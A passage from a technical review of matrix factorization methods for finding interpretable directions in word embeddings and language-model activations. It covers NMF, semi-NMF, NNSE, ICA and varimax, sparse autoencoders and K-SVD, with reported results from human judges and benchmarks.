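where S holds the similarity of every pair of items. For vectors with negative entries they use the similarity exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is always positive, and set σ to 0.4 times the median distance between items. Rotating the embedding changes no distance, so it leaves the result unchanged. This is a real advantage if the original axes are arbitrary. But two items at the median distance have a similarity of only 0.04, so the factorization mostly reflects which items are close neighbours. It also returns codes without basis vectors in the original space, and for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens S would have about 65 billion entries.

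Mahner and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including human judgements, brain recordings and CLIP's embeddings of 1,854 pictures of objects. In the densely sampled datasets, W explained a median of 88% of the variation in the similarities. They found dimensions for colour and for living things in CLIP. The dimensions from word associations covering 8,647 cue words predicted people's ratings of how pleasant words are with a correlation of 0.84, and of how familiar they are with a correlation of 0.59. This is stronger evidence that the whole set of dimensions contains useful information than that each dimension has a meaning, because the prediction combined all of them.

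### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but lets the basis vectors have negative entries, so the embedding needs no preparation. The best dictionary for given codes is now an ordinary least-squares solution, and only the codes need a multiplicative rule:

D ← (CᵀC + λI)⁻¹CᵀX

C ← C ⊙ √( ([XDᵀ]₊ + C[DDᵀ]₋) / ([XDᵀ]₋ + C[DDᵀ]₊) )

Here [M]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix M and sets the rest to zero, [M]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative entries and sets the rest to zero, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable.

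For the four words, the semi-NMF basis vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give animals and vehicles one direction each, so each vector can be named after one group. The error is 4. The SVD reaches the same error with only one vector, but that vector represents both groups, one with positive coefficients and the other with negative coefficients.

However, vectors with negative entries can cancel again. If the two basis vectors tilt slightly, to (1, −0.1) and (−1, −0.1), the error falls from 4 to about 3.3, because semi-NMF can now rebuild dog and bus exactly. It rebuilds dog with a weight of 6.5 on the first vector and 3.5 on the second, and most of the two contributions cancel. Dog's weight on the second vector, the "vehicle" one, is now higher than car's, which is 2.9. In this example, the smaller error comes with the less interpretable basis. Limiting the size of the weights, or how many can be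 nonzero, would discourage such solutions, and the best-known applications of semi-NMF to language add some form of sparsity.

### Rank, starting values and local optima

NMF users must choose k, the number of basis vectors, and reconstruction error is little help because adding a vector never increases the best achievable error. The choice matters more than for the SVD because increasing k in NMF can change all the basis vectors instead of just adding new ones.

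Mahner and colleagues choose k by hiding some of the similarities, fitting W to the rest and checking how well WWᵀ predicts the hidden values. The similarities are so closely related that if entries are hidden at random, the visible ones can determine the hidden ones, and the test then favours too many dimensions. To avoid this, they fit each version of W to a deliberately sparse selection of the similarities. They also warn that surplus dimensions, which fit only noise or accidents of sampling, "may appear semantically coherent". A reader could therefore find a good name for such a dimension and have no reason to suspect it.

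Others choose k by looking at the result. In *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire used NMF to group the features active in a single generated image. The input came from a sparse autoencoder and was already non-negative. They found that three to eight groups usually gave the most intuitive division, such as "galloping horse", "grassy field" and "background trees". NMF also tended to produce groups made up entirely of features that only record position, which appeared as stripes along the edges of the image. The researchers removed these features before fitting, which partly explains the clean division into objects.

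Starting values matter too, because an algorithm that only takes steps that reduce the error can stop at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves although a better solution exists elsewhere. Lu and colleagues compared nine established algorithms, running each from nine starting points and keeping its best result. Their own method starts from the truncated SVD, whose factors violate the constraint because they contain negative numbers, and looks for a rotation that makes them as nearly non-negative as possible. The rotation leaves the product of the factors unchanged, and therefore the error too. The method then repairs any remaining negative entries and reduces the error until it reaches a local optimum.

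When every algorithm had the same time, the new method's error was up to 8.4% lower than that of the best rival on three real data sets (photographs of a face, counts of nouns and verbs, and recordings of spoken digits). On artificial data, some rivals had errors up to 25% higher. Most of the difference was due to speed, since the rivals reached nearly the same error when given long enough, sometimes days. In more than 400 experiments, Lu and colleagues found only four clear cases of different local optima.

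This is reassuring about local optima but less so about stopping early. When a competing method's error was even slightly above the minimum, far fewer of its basis vectors matched those of the new method. Two runs can therefore have almost the same error and still produce quite different basis vectors for a reader to name. For the recordings, the rotated SVD was already non-negative when Lu and colleagues used 40, 80 or 100 basis vectors, but not when they used 10 or 20. With 40 or more, NMF had exactly the same error as the SVD, and only the constraint distinguished its basis from the singular vectors. None of these tables held embeddings, so the figures may not apply to embeddings.

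### Non-Negative Sparse Embedding

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) provided the first strong evidence from human judges on word embeddings in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. They argued from psychology that a word's description should store only positive facts. For example, people asked to describe a dog do not mention that it has no wheels. They also argued that each description should be short, although the whole vocabulary needs many different properties.

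Their method, NNSE, minimises

Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − cᵢD‖² + λ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ),

with non-negative codes and basis vectors no longer than 1. The second term penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero. The basis vectors may contain negative numbers, so in spite of its name NNSE is a sparse form of semi-NMF. It needs to be, because the input was not a table of raw counts. Murphy and colleagues collected counts from a very large sample of web pages, converted them to PPMI, and used the SVD to compress them to 2,000 columns for 35,560 words. They then applied both NNSE and a further SVD to this compressed table.

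The SVD version captured similarity well, and its nearest neighbours for "pear" included mango, plum and melon. But "pear" had its largest weight on a dimension whose top words included "action", "records" and "government". In the NNSE version with 1,000 dimensions, a word had nonzero weights on about 51 of them on average. "Motorbike" had a weight of 0.69 on a dimension for motorcycles and cycling, 0.35 on one for leisure vehicles such as canoes and scooters, and smaller weights on dimensions for car sales, accident lawyers and motor racing.

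Murphy and colleagues then ran the word intrusion test with paid workers. Three workers judged each set of six words, and a dimension passed if most of them found the intruder.

| Number of dimensions | SVD: intruders found (%) | NNSE: intruders found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.0 | 72.0 |
| 300 | 46.3 | 92.3 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 85.7 |

Both methods factorized the same table, so the SVD's error must have been at least as small as NNSE's at every number of dimensions. Yet people found the SVD's basis much harder to interpret. At their best, the two methods predicted human similarity judgements and patterns of brain activity about equally well, although for the similarity judgements NNSE needed around 1,000 dimensions and the SVD only 200 to 300.

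The comparison has two weaknesses. NNSE differs from the SVD in both sparsity and non-negativity, so the result does not show which helped. The test also used only the highest-scoring words, which lie at one end of each singular vector. If usually only one end is interpretable, as Musil and Mareček found for ICA, the test would have missed about half of the interpretable singular vectors. Doubling the SVD's scores, a generous correction, would reverse the result at 50 dimensions and close the gap at 300, but NNSE would still be far ahead at 1,000.

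### Neuron groups in Llama, Gemma and GPT-2

The most detailed recent test of semi-NMF, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* by Shafran, Geiger and Geva, applied it to activations in the MLP blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. An MLP block computes a value for each of several thousand neurons, then multiplies these values by a weight matrix to get what it adds to the token's internal vector. The researchers stacked the neuron values for many tokens into a matrix and factorized it. Each basis vector is therefore a group of neurons that tend to be active together, and multiplying it by the same weight matrix gives the group's effect on the internal vector. At every step of the factorization, the researchers kept only the largest 1% of entries in each basis vector (5% for GPT-2) and set the others to zero.

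The researchers used 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts, and extracted between 100 and 400 basis vectors, which they call features. Starting values made little difference to quality, but the factorization took about 3,300 iterations on average from random values, compared with 2,500 from the SVD and 1,500 from k-means clusters.

To name a feature, GPT-4o-mini read the passages with the largest weights on it and described what they shared. One feature responded to the word "resonate", another to implementing or establishing something, and a third to historical documents. The model then wrote five new sentences that fitted the description and five unrelated ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity between the feature and any token's activation. The concept detection score is

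log (average for fitting sentences / average for unrelated sentences).

A positive score means that new sentences fitting the description resembled the feature more than the other sentences did. Over 75% of features had positive scores across the models and layers tested. The average score was 2.99 in Llama's first layer and 0.48 in its last. Taking natural logarithms, the fitting sentences' measured resemblance to the feature was about 20 times as high as the others' in the first layer and about 1.6 times as high in the last.

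This test is better than reading a list of top passages, because the sentences are new and half of them should score low. It is still lenient. The unrelated sentences had to avoid the topic completely, so a feature for all public institutions could pass under the label "schools". A score only slightly above zero also counts as positive. Semi-NMF scored roughly the same as large public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and higher than small SAEs that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences. The second comparison is less informative, because SAEs are difficult to train on so little data.

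The other test was steering. The researchers gave a model the words "I think that", amplified or suppressed one feature while it continued the text, and had GPT-4o-mini rate from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared and how fluent the text was. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each, and kept the best setting. Semi-NMF did better than the SAEs in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples because it subtracts the average vector of 72 unrelated sentences from the average vector of 72 sentences about the concept.

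The effects were modest in absolute terms. The combined score for concept and fluency in Llama ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in a later one, out of a possible 2. In the later layers, the descriptions came from the tokens that a feature made more or less likely, not from the passages that activated it. Steering in those layers shows that a feature can push the output in a predicted direction, but it does not test whether a name based on the top-activating inputs is right.

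A smaller experiment supports the idea of parts more directly. Shafran and colleagues found that the features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each feature also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large made all seven day names more likely. Amplifying the neurons specific to Sunday made "Sunday" more likely and the other six less likely. The other days behaved similarly, with a few exceptions among neighbouring days. The shared and day-specific neurons thus had separate effects on the model, which low reconstruction error does not guarantee.

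MLP activations differ from embeddings in ways that favour this method. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so individual neurons are natural units and a small group of them may have its own role. The model applies no such function to the columns of an embedding table, and a group of 1% of them may mean nothing. Each row of the activation matrix also represents a single occurrence of a token rather than all its uses. The study used fewer than 500 features and relied on language models as judges, although their ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of 50 examples. Barez and colleagues conclude that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs at small scale and that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

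### Matching the model's predictions

NMF may find a recognisable part that the model doesn't use. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to using NMF to explain image classifiers. They split a classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector of activations, and a head, which turns the vector into probabilities for classes such as "train" or "church". They argue that NMF of the activations favours directions of high variance, which need not be the ones that determine the class. If the reconstruction differs from the original vector by a small vector δ, the head multiplies δ by its weights, and large weights can turn a small error into a large change in the prediction.

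To check this, they took images that a classifier labelled correctly and replaced each activation vector with its NMF reconstruction. For the class "train", the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 40% with CRAFT, an earlier NMF method. In another class, every label stayed correct, but the probabilities changed considerably.

Their remedy is to add a second term to the error:

½‖X − CD‖² + λ KL(h(X) ‖ h(CD)).

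Here h gives the head's predictions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A small divergence guarantees that the probabilities change little, whereas a small reconstruction error does not. The multiplicative updates no longer apply, so Bhusal and colleagues use gradient steps and set any negative entries to zero after each step.

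They compared this method, FACE, with CRAFT and ICE, another NMF method, using 25 basis vectors each. The deletion score below is higher when accuracy falls faster as they remove the basis vectors ranked most important. The figures are for the ResNet-34 classifier on three image datasets.

| Images | Method | Mean squared error | Divergence of predictions | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
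| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

ICE had the smallest reconstruction error and the lowest deletion score on all three collections, and a second classifier gave the same pattern. The methods also differ in other ways, such as whether they factorize whole images or crops, so the error is not the only possible cause. But the table is clear evidence against using reconstruction error to decide which basis better reflects a model's decisions. FACE's advantage in divergence is less surprising because its extra term minimises divergence, and its lead over CRAFT on ImageNet was small. FACE also needs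 tuning. The best λ was about 0.00001 for ImageNet and COCO but 100,000 for CelebA, and very large values worsened the results on ImageNet and COCO.

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE only on convolutional image classifiers, and they did not ask people to interpret its basis vectors. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's most important basis vector highlighted hair, while FACE's highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier relies on the face. If so, a person looking only at the highlighted patches would be less likely to connect FACE's basis vector with gray hair than CRAFT's, even though FACE's is more faithful to the classifier.

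## The case for independence and sparsity

Non-negativity narrows the choice of basis most when the data contain many true zeros, which embeddings rarely do. The other two criteria, independence and sparsity, apply directly to signed values. Supporters of both accept that low reconstruction error alone does not determine the basis, so they also require a statistical property that they expect meaningful directions to have.

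### Whitening and rotation

ICA begins with PCA and then throws away the information that PCA uses to rank directions. After subtracting the column means, so that X = UΣVᵀ, it computes

Z = √n XVΣ⁻¹ = √n U.

Every column of Z has a variance of 1, and no two columns are correlated. Statisticians call this step whitening. If R is any rotation, ZR is white too, and

X = (ZR)(RᵀΣVᵀ/√n)

holds exactly. ZR contains the codes, and the rows of RᵀΣVᵀ/√n are the basis vectors. They are usually not perpendicular, so ICA is free of the restriction that led the SVD to mix fish with metals. But there are infinitely many rotations, and neither variance nor error favours any of them.

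Suppose a whitened table has twelve words, eight of which score zero in every column. The last two columns give the scores after a 45-degree rotation.

| Word | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 2.45 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| ice | −2.45 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| buy | 0 | 2.45 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| sell | 0 | −2.45 | −1.73 | 1.73 |
| eight others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

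Both bases reconstruct the table exactly, and all four columns have a variance of 1. Before the rotation, one axis runs from "fire" to "ice" and the other from "buy" to "sell". After the rotation, "fire" ties with "buy" at the top of one axis and with "sell" at the top of the other.

### Varimax and the bell curve

The two bases differ in kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the scores, after subtracting their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Fourth powers give great weight to a few large scores, so the original axes have a kurtosis of 6, while the rotated ones have exactly 3.

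Mixing generally has this effect. Suppose several independent sources each have a variance of 1, and a direction mixes them with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. If κᵢ is the amount by which the kurtosis of source i exceeds 3, the excess for the mixture is

κ = w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …

An equal mixture of ten similar sources therefore has only a tenth of the excess of one source. This is an instance of the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities approach a bell curve. (In the example, kurtosis falls all the way to 3 because no word scores on both axes, so the two scores are not strictly independent.) ICA looks for the directions whose scores are farthest from a bell curve, on the assumption that these directions are the least mixed.

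Psychologists were rotating bases long before anyone had word embeddings. They wanted to reduce exam results to a few abilities, such as linguistic and mathematical intelligence, and found that rotated principal components were easier to name. Henry Kaiser's varimax method, published in 1958, chooses the rotation that maximises

Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ² )² ],

where sᵢⱼ is the rotated score of item i on axis j. This is the variance of the squared scores, added up over the axes. It is large when each axis has a few big scores and many near zero. On whitened data the second term is constant, so varimax simply maximises total kurtosis.

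Critics objected that all rotations fit the data equally well, so the rotated axes could not mean anything. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, answer that this objection holds only if the underlying factors are normally distributed. They rely on Maxwell's theorem that the normal distribution is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. They prove that varimax can recover the correct rotation from the data if the factors are independent and have kurtosis above 3.

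They also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. Sparse scores therefore differ from a bell curve in the way that varimax rewards, which is the main link between independence and sparsity. In data on 300,000 New York Times articles, the articles formed long streaks at an angle to the leading principal component axes, and varimax rotated the axes to line up with the streaks. However, the theorem assumes that independent factors exist, and varimax would return a rotation even for data without any.

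### FastICA

The most widely used ICA algorithm, FastICA, finds such directions one step at a time. It starts with a random unit vector w in the whitened space, and each item z has the score w·z. The algorithm then repeats the update

w ← mean[ z tanh(w·z) ] − mean[ 1 − tanh²(w·z) ] w

and rescales w to length 1, until its direction stops changing except for its sign. The first term turns w towards items with large scores. If the data followed a bell curve in every direction, the second term would cancel the first exactly, so only the departure from a bell curve moves w. In the twelve-word example, a vector that starts 30 degrees from the fire–ice axis is within 5 degrees of it after one update and within 2 degrees after the next. To find several directions, the algorithm keeps them perpendicular in the whitened space.

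The tanh function in FastICA levels off for large scores, whereas the fourth powers in varimax grow quickly. A few extreme items therefore affect FastICA less than varimax, which may be one reason the two methods give different bases for the same embeddings.

The signs and order of ICA axes are arbitrary. Yamagiwa and colleagues flipped each axis so that its longer tail was positive, then sorted the axes by skewness. Flipping is a sensible way to decide which end to name, since usually only one end of an axis is interpretable.

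### Four bases for the same word vectors

Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional word embeddings on 17 million words of English, whitened them, and applied four rotations: PCA, varimax, ICA, and ZCA, which stays as close as possible to the embedding's original axes. All four bases reconstruct the embeddings perfectly. Rotation also leaves the distances between words unchanged, so any difference in DistRatio comes only from which words rank highest on each axis.

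The comparison also tested how few axes a word needs by keeping only the ten largest of its 300 scores and setting the others to zero. The resulting vectors were then used to solve analogies and predict human similarity ratings. The table gives the share of analogies with the right answer among the top ten candidates, and the rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Basis | DistRatio | Analogies with 10 scores | Similarity with 10 scores |
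|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

With all 300 scores, every basis reaches 0.54 on analogies and 0.45 on similarity. ICA thus concentrates the same information in fewer axes. DistRatio is only a proxy for human judgement, but its preference for closely packed top words cannot explain the result of the second test.

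The third piece of evidence is that ICA finds some of the same axes in different languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, and used translated words to find which axes corresponded. They found matching axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. PCA axes matched much less well. In a translation test from English into five European languages, the nearest word after matching the axes was correct 19.5% of the time with ICA and 0.9% with PCA. A mapping learned directly from translation pairs reached 84.7%, so the shared axes leave out much of what the languages have in common. But two embeddings trained on different texts are unlikely to produce the same axis by accident, so a match is better evidence than a plausible list of words in one language.

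A search for unusual directions can also find them by chance when there are few items per dimension. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this unlikely with 50,000 words and 300 dimensions.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, extended the comparison to five models, including GPT-2, and found more than 100 axes common to all five. In one of their examples, "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.485 in both the PCA and the ICA basis, because rotation preserves it. In the ICA basis, a single axis for the spectrum contributes 0.296 of this, while PCA spreads the similarity thinly over many axes. "Light" also scores fairly high on a boxing axis, presumably because of weight classes. Yamagiwa et al. acknowledge that the top words do not always reveal what an axis means.

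### Sparse coding and overcomplete dictionaries

ICA can return at most d basis vectors for a d-dimensional embedding. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of them must share a basis vector or have none. Many researchers believe that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called the superposition hypothesis. They expect each embedding to be a sum of a few vectors from a much larger set, so they look for an overcomplete dictionary, whose basis vectors they call atoms.

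With an overcomplete dictionary, an item no longer has a unique exact code. Take the table of fish at (1, 0) and metals at (0.6, 0.8), and add ten birds at (0, 1). A dictionary with one atom for each group can rebuild every item exactly from a single atom, which two perpendicular singular vectors could not do. But a metal is also 0.6 times the fish atom plus 0.8 times the bird atom, and it has infinitely many other codes with zero error.

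Sparse coding chooses among them by adding a penalty on the weights:

minimise ‖X − CD‖² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|, with no atom longer than 1.

The limit on length prevents the algorithm from making the weights small by making the atoms long. For a metal, the code with one atom has a total weight of 1, while the mixture of fish and bird has 1.4, so the penalty is smaller for the single atom. The penalty also shrinks that atom's weight. With λ = 0.2, the best weight is 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.01. Sparse coding therefore has a larger error by design, as NNSE did. A common alternative avoids the shrinkage by replacing the penalty with a limit of s nonzero weights per item.

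In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn pretrained word embeddings into longer codes that were non-negative and mostly zero. They optimised the codes directly, whereas *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used a small neural network to compute 1,000 values between 0 and 1 from each 300-dimensional embedding and reconstruct the embedding from them. One penalty kept the average values low, and another pushed individual values towards 0 or 1.

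They tested both methods with human judges, who had to find one intruder among five words. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Embeddings | Original (%) | Faruqui and colleagues (%) | SPINE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

The original GloVe axes did barely better than chance. Part of SPINE's lead over the earlier method may come from tuning, because Subramanian and colleagues chose their settings for coherent top words, while Faruqui and colleagues had tuned theirs for word similarity. During SPINE's tuning, settings that produced more coherent dimensions also produced larger reconstruction errors, and the resulting embeddings did worse in other tasks. Subramanian and colleagues therefore set a maximum error to keep the embeddings useful and picked the most coherent version below it. Minimising the error would have produced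 less readable dimensions.

### Sparse autoencoders

SPINE was an early SAE. A simple modern one uses the formulas

c = max(0, xW + b) and x̂ = cD + b′,

where x is an activation, c its code and x̂ the reconstruction. W, D, b and b′ are learned, and D is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of them by gradient descent to reduce the error plus a sparsity penalty. The offset b acts as a threshold, because an atom stays at zero unless x points strongly enough in the right direction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the s largest entries of c.

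The main advantage of SAEs over older sparse coding algorithms is speed. Finding the best sparse code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, whereas an SAE computes its code with a single matrix multiplication. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, the Anthropic researchers who popularised SAEs in 2023 chose them over older algorithms because SAEs could handle very large datasets and because the older methods might be too powerful. An elaborate search could recover features that the model itself could not extract from its activations with its own simple operations.

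Google trained each SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) cite the amount of training SAEs need as a reason to try ICA first and see how much of the same structure it finds.

### ICA in language models

A 2023 experiment seemed to settle that question against ICA. Researchers developing sparse dictionaries for language models compared them with PCA, ICA, random directions and single neurons in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each direction, GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated it and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict activations on five other strongly activating passages and five random ones. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

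In an MLP layer, the sparse dictionary did better than every alternative. PCA and ICA did no better than neurons, although about the first 30 of the 2,048 PCA directions were highly interpretable. Sparse atoms have a threshold that removes weak activations, which might have given them an unfair advantage, but they still did better without the threshold.

The results were less clear for the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The sparse dictionary scored no higher than single coordinates on the combined set of passages, but it scored higher on both the strong passages and the random ones when the researchers scored them separately. Some coordinates were high throughout a passage full of numbers, for example, so an explanation such as "numbers" could tell strong passages from random ones without predicting anything about individual tokens. The experiment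 covered only 40 to 150 directions per method.

Liu and Han reply that the ICA result came from a standard software version of FastICA that often fails on language model activations. Some tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which distort the whitening. A few directions may also never settle, and the usual stopping rule then rejects the whole fit. They made three changes:

- They scaled every activation to length 1 before subtracting the mean.
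- If some directions were still moving at the end, they accepted the fit as long as 95% had settled, and marked the others as unstable.
- If a layer failed even this test, they halved the number of directions and tried again.

With a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small and the full number of directions, the standard procedure succeeded in 2 of the 12 layers. Scaling and the looser stopping rule raised this to 10. The reply is plausible, and it fits the good results that Yamagiwa and colleagues got from standard software, since they used word embeddings and BERT rather than the residual streams of recent models. However, it doesn't show that the 2023 fit failed, because Liu and Han used different models and layers and did not repeat that experiment with their own procedure.

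They also fitted ICA to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. In all three models, random directions had a kurtosis close to that of a normal distribution, SAE atoms had a higher kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. This is expected for ICA, which searches for directions with high kurtosis. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training only rewards accurate reconstruction from few atoms. The two criteria thus lead to directions with similar statistics, but often not to the same directions, since most ICA directions had only a moderate cosine similarity with the nearest SAE atom.

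Liu and Han then used two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, measures how well a few directions can identify a category. To identify world news, for example, the test averages the activations over each article, picks the directions that best separate world news from other articles, and trains a simple classifier on only those directions. Across eight datasets, ICA was competitive with large public SAEs and did better than PCA in all three models. In one layer of Gemma, it also did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so a small dictionary alone does not explain ICA's results.

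The second test, targeted probe perturbation, sets the directions most associated with one category to zero and rebuilds the activation. With a good basis, this should disrupt the classifier for that category and leave the others alone. ICA did better than the public SAEs when a small or moderate number of directions were removed. With larger numbers, the SAEs matched and sometimes outperformed ICA, because the same number of directions is a much larger share of an ICA basis. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings.

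These are good results for a method with no large dictionary to train. PCA can use the same number of directions, so its weaker scores are evidence that kurtosis is a better criterion than variance for choosing them. But in both tests a direction scores well if it is useful for a category, so one that mixed world news with something absent from the test articles could still do well.

ICA is also biased towards directions that respond to single words and short phrases. Directions with higher kurtosis generally needed less of the preceding text to reproduce their activation, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Annotators could label most of a random sample of ICA directions, but single words and short phrases are also the easiest patterns to recognise in a list of examples.

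### A stronger optimiser

An SAE might find a poor dictionary because its one-step encoder is too simple. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, tested this with K-SVD, a 2006 algorithm that alternates between updating the codes and the dictionary. To find a code, it picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts the matching part, and repeats on the remainder until it has used s atoms. To improve an atom, it takes the activations that use that atom, subtracts the contributions of all the other atoms, and replaces the atom with the first singular vector of what is left. SVD is thus one small step in a sparse method, applied to a different group of activations for each atom. If each activation could use only one atom, the procedure would resemble k-means clustering.

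Valentin and colleagues rearranged the calculation so it could run in batches on many processors. For 2.6 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and 4,096 atoms, this reduced the estimated time from over 30 days to about 8 minutes. On six SAEBench measures, the dictionaries were generally competitive with those of SAEs, except on automated interpretability, which measures how well short descriptions capture the atoms.

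They suspect that near-duplicate atoms explain the exception. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. A theorem guarantees that standard methods can find the correct code if

s < ½(1 + 1/μ).

With 4,096 atoms in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, μ cannot be smaller than about 0.014, so the guarantee covers at most 36 active atoms, even for an ideal dictionary. Valentin and colleagues used 20, 40 or 80. Their dictionaries were also far from ideal because some pairs of atoms were almost parallel. This puts μ near 1, where the guarantee covers only one active atom. Codes can still be correct outside the guarantee, but the theory does not ensure it.

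A variant of the algorithm fits a small group of atoms first and then fits larger groups to the remaining error. It produced fewer near-duplicates and scored better on automated interpretability, but was slightly worse at preserving the language model's predictions. These results are consistent with the paper's explanation but do not prove it, because the variant changes more than the similarity between atoms.

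The results for images support the same conclusion as those for text. On activations from the image model DINOv2-B, the new algorithm had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE, explaining 81.7% of the variance against 79.4%. Their automated interpretability scores were nearly equal, at 0.802 for the new algorithm and 0.797 for the SAE. But the SAE's individual atoms matched the categories better. When a classifier could use only one atom to recognise a category, its accuracy was 0.932 with the SAE and 0.893 with the new algorithm.

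Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different algorithms may perform alike because both are close to the best possible result. That would be reassuring about SAE training, but it would not establish that the atoms are the model's own concepts. Both algorithms look for a sparse dictionary with a small error, so any fault in that goal would affect both. Similar scores also do not mean that the algorithms found the same atoms.

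### Sparse dictionaries of token tables

A token table seems ideal for these methods because every row is known in advance and no choice of sample texts can leave a concept out. Liu and Han fitted ICA to the token tables of all three models. In Qwen's table, "king" and "queen" both scored high on a direction they labelled royal. "Queen" also scored high on directions for women and the letter Q, and "king" on one for the letter K. The basis separated meaning from spelling, at least for these words.

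Researchers have also trained SAEs on token tables and obtained fairly small errors, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the tables have few rows. Gemma's has 256,000, whereas an SAE on its layers is trained on billions of activations. Valentin and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions about the codes, the number of examples needed to identify a dictionary grows at least with the square of the number of atoms. Researchers can collect more activations by running the model on more text, but they can't get more token vectors because the vocabulary has a fixed size.

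A dictionary with one atom for every token trivially rebuilds the table perfectly, with a single nonzero weight in each code. Each atom has an obvious name, but the dictionary only repeats the table. A useful dictionary has to be much smaller than the vocabulary and show what different tokens share. Even then, its error means little unless it is compared with the error of a dictionary of random directions.

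One proposal is to track how the error changes while a language model trains. Because the table is small, researchers could use a slower and more thorough search for sparse codes than an SAE provides, and apply it to successive checkpoints. If the error fell steadily towards zero, the part the dictionary could not rebuild might be noise that training was removing. If it levelled off above zero, the table might contain structure that a sum of a few atoms does not describe, such as tokens arranged in a circle.

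The same proposal includes a test of whether the token table contains much worth explaining. Researchers would train GPT-2 from scratch with a fixed, random token table and measure how much worse it predicts text. They could also replace one row of a trained table with random numbers and see how well further training repairs the damage. If a model did almost as well with random rows, its other layers could supply most of the information it needs about each token, and even a very readable basis for the token table would explain little of how the model works.

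## Does low reconstruction error single out one basis?

The four criteria generally lead to different bases. A close fit to the embedding matrix does not show which basis is right, because infinitely many pairs of a code matrix C and a dictionary D have the same product.

### The invertible matrix in the middle

Take any invertible matrix A with k rows and k columns. Then

CD = (CA)(A⁻¹D),

because A times its inverse is the identity matrix. CA is a new code matrix and A⁻¹D is a new dictionary. Each new basis vector is a mixture of the old ones, and the new weights compensate exactly for the mixing. No entry of the rebuilt embeddings changes, so the reconstruction error and the explained variance stay the same.

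Conversely, if two dictionaries each contain k linearly independent vectors and span the same subspace, some invertible matrix A transforms one into the other. The lowest error a dictionary can reach therefore depends only on the subspace it spans.

Some of this freedom is harmless. A basis vector for animals still stands for animals if we change its position in the list or double its length. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) therefore calls a factorization identifiable if its solution matches the true factors up to order and scale. But with 300 basis vectors, A has 90,000 entries, and rescaling changes only 300 of them.

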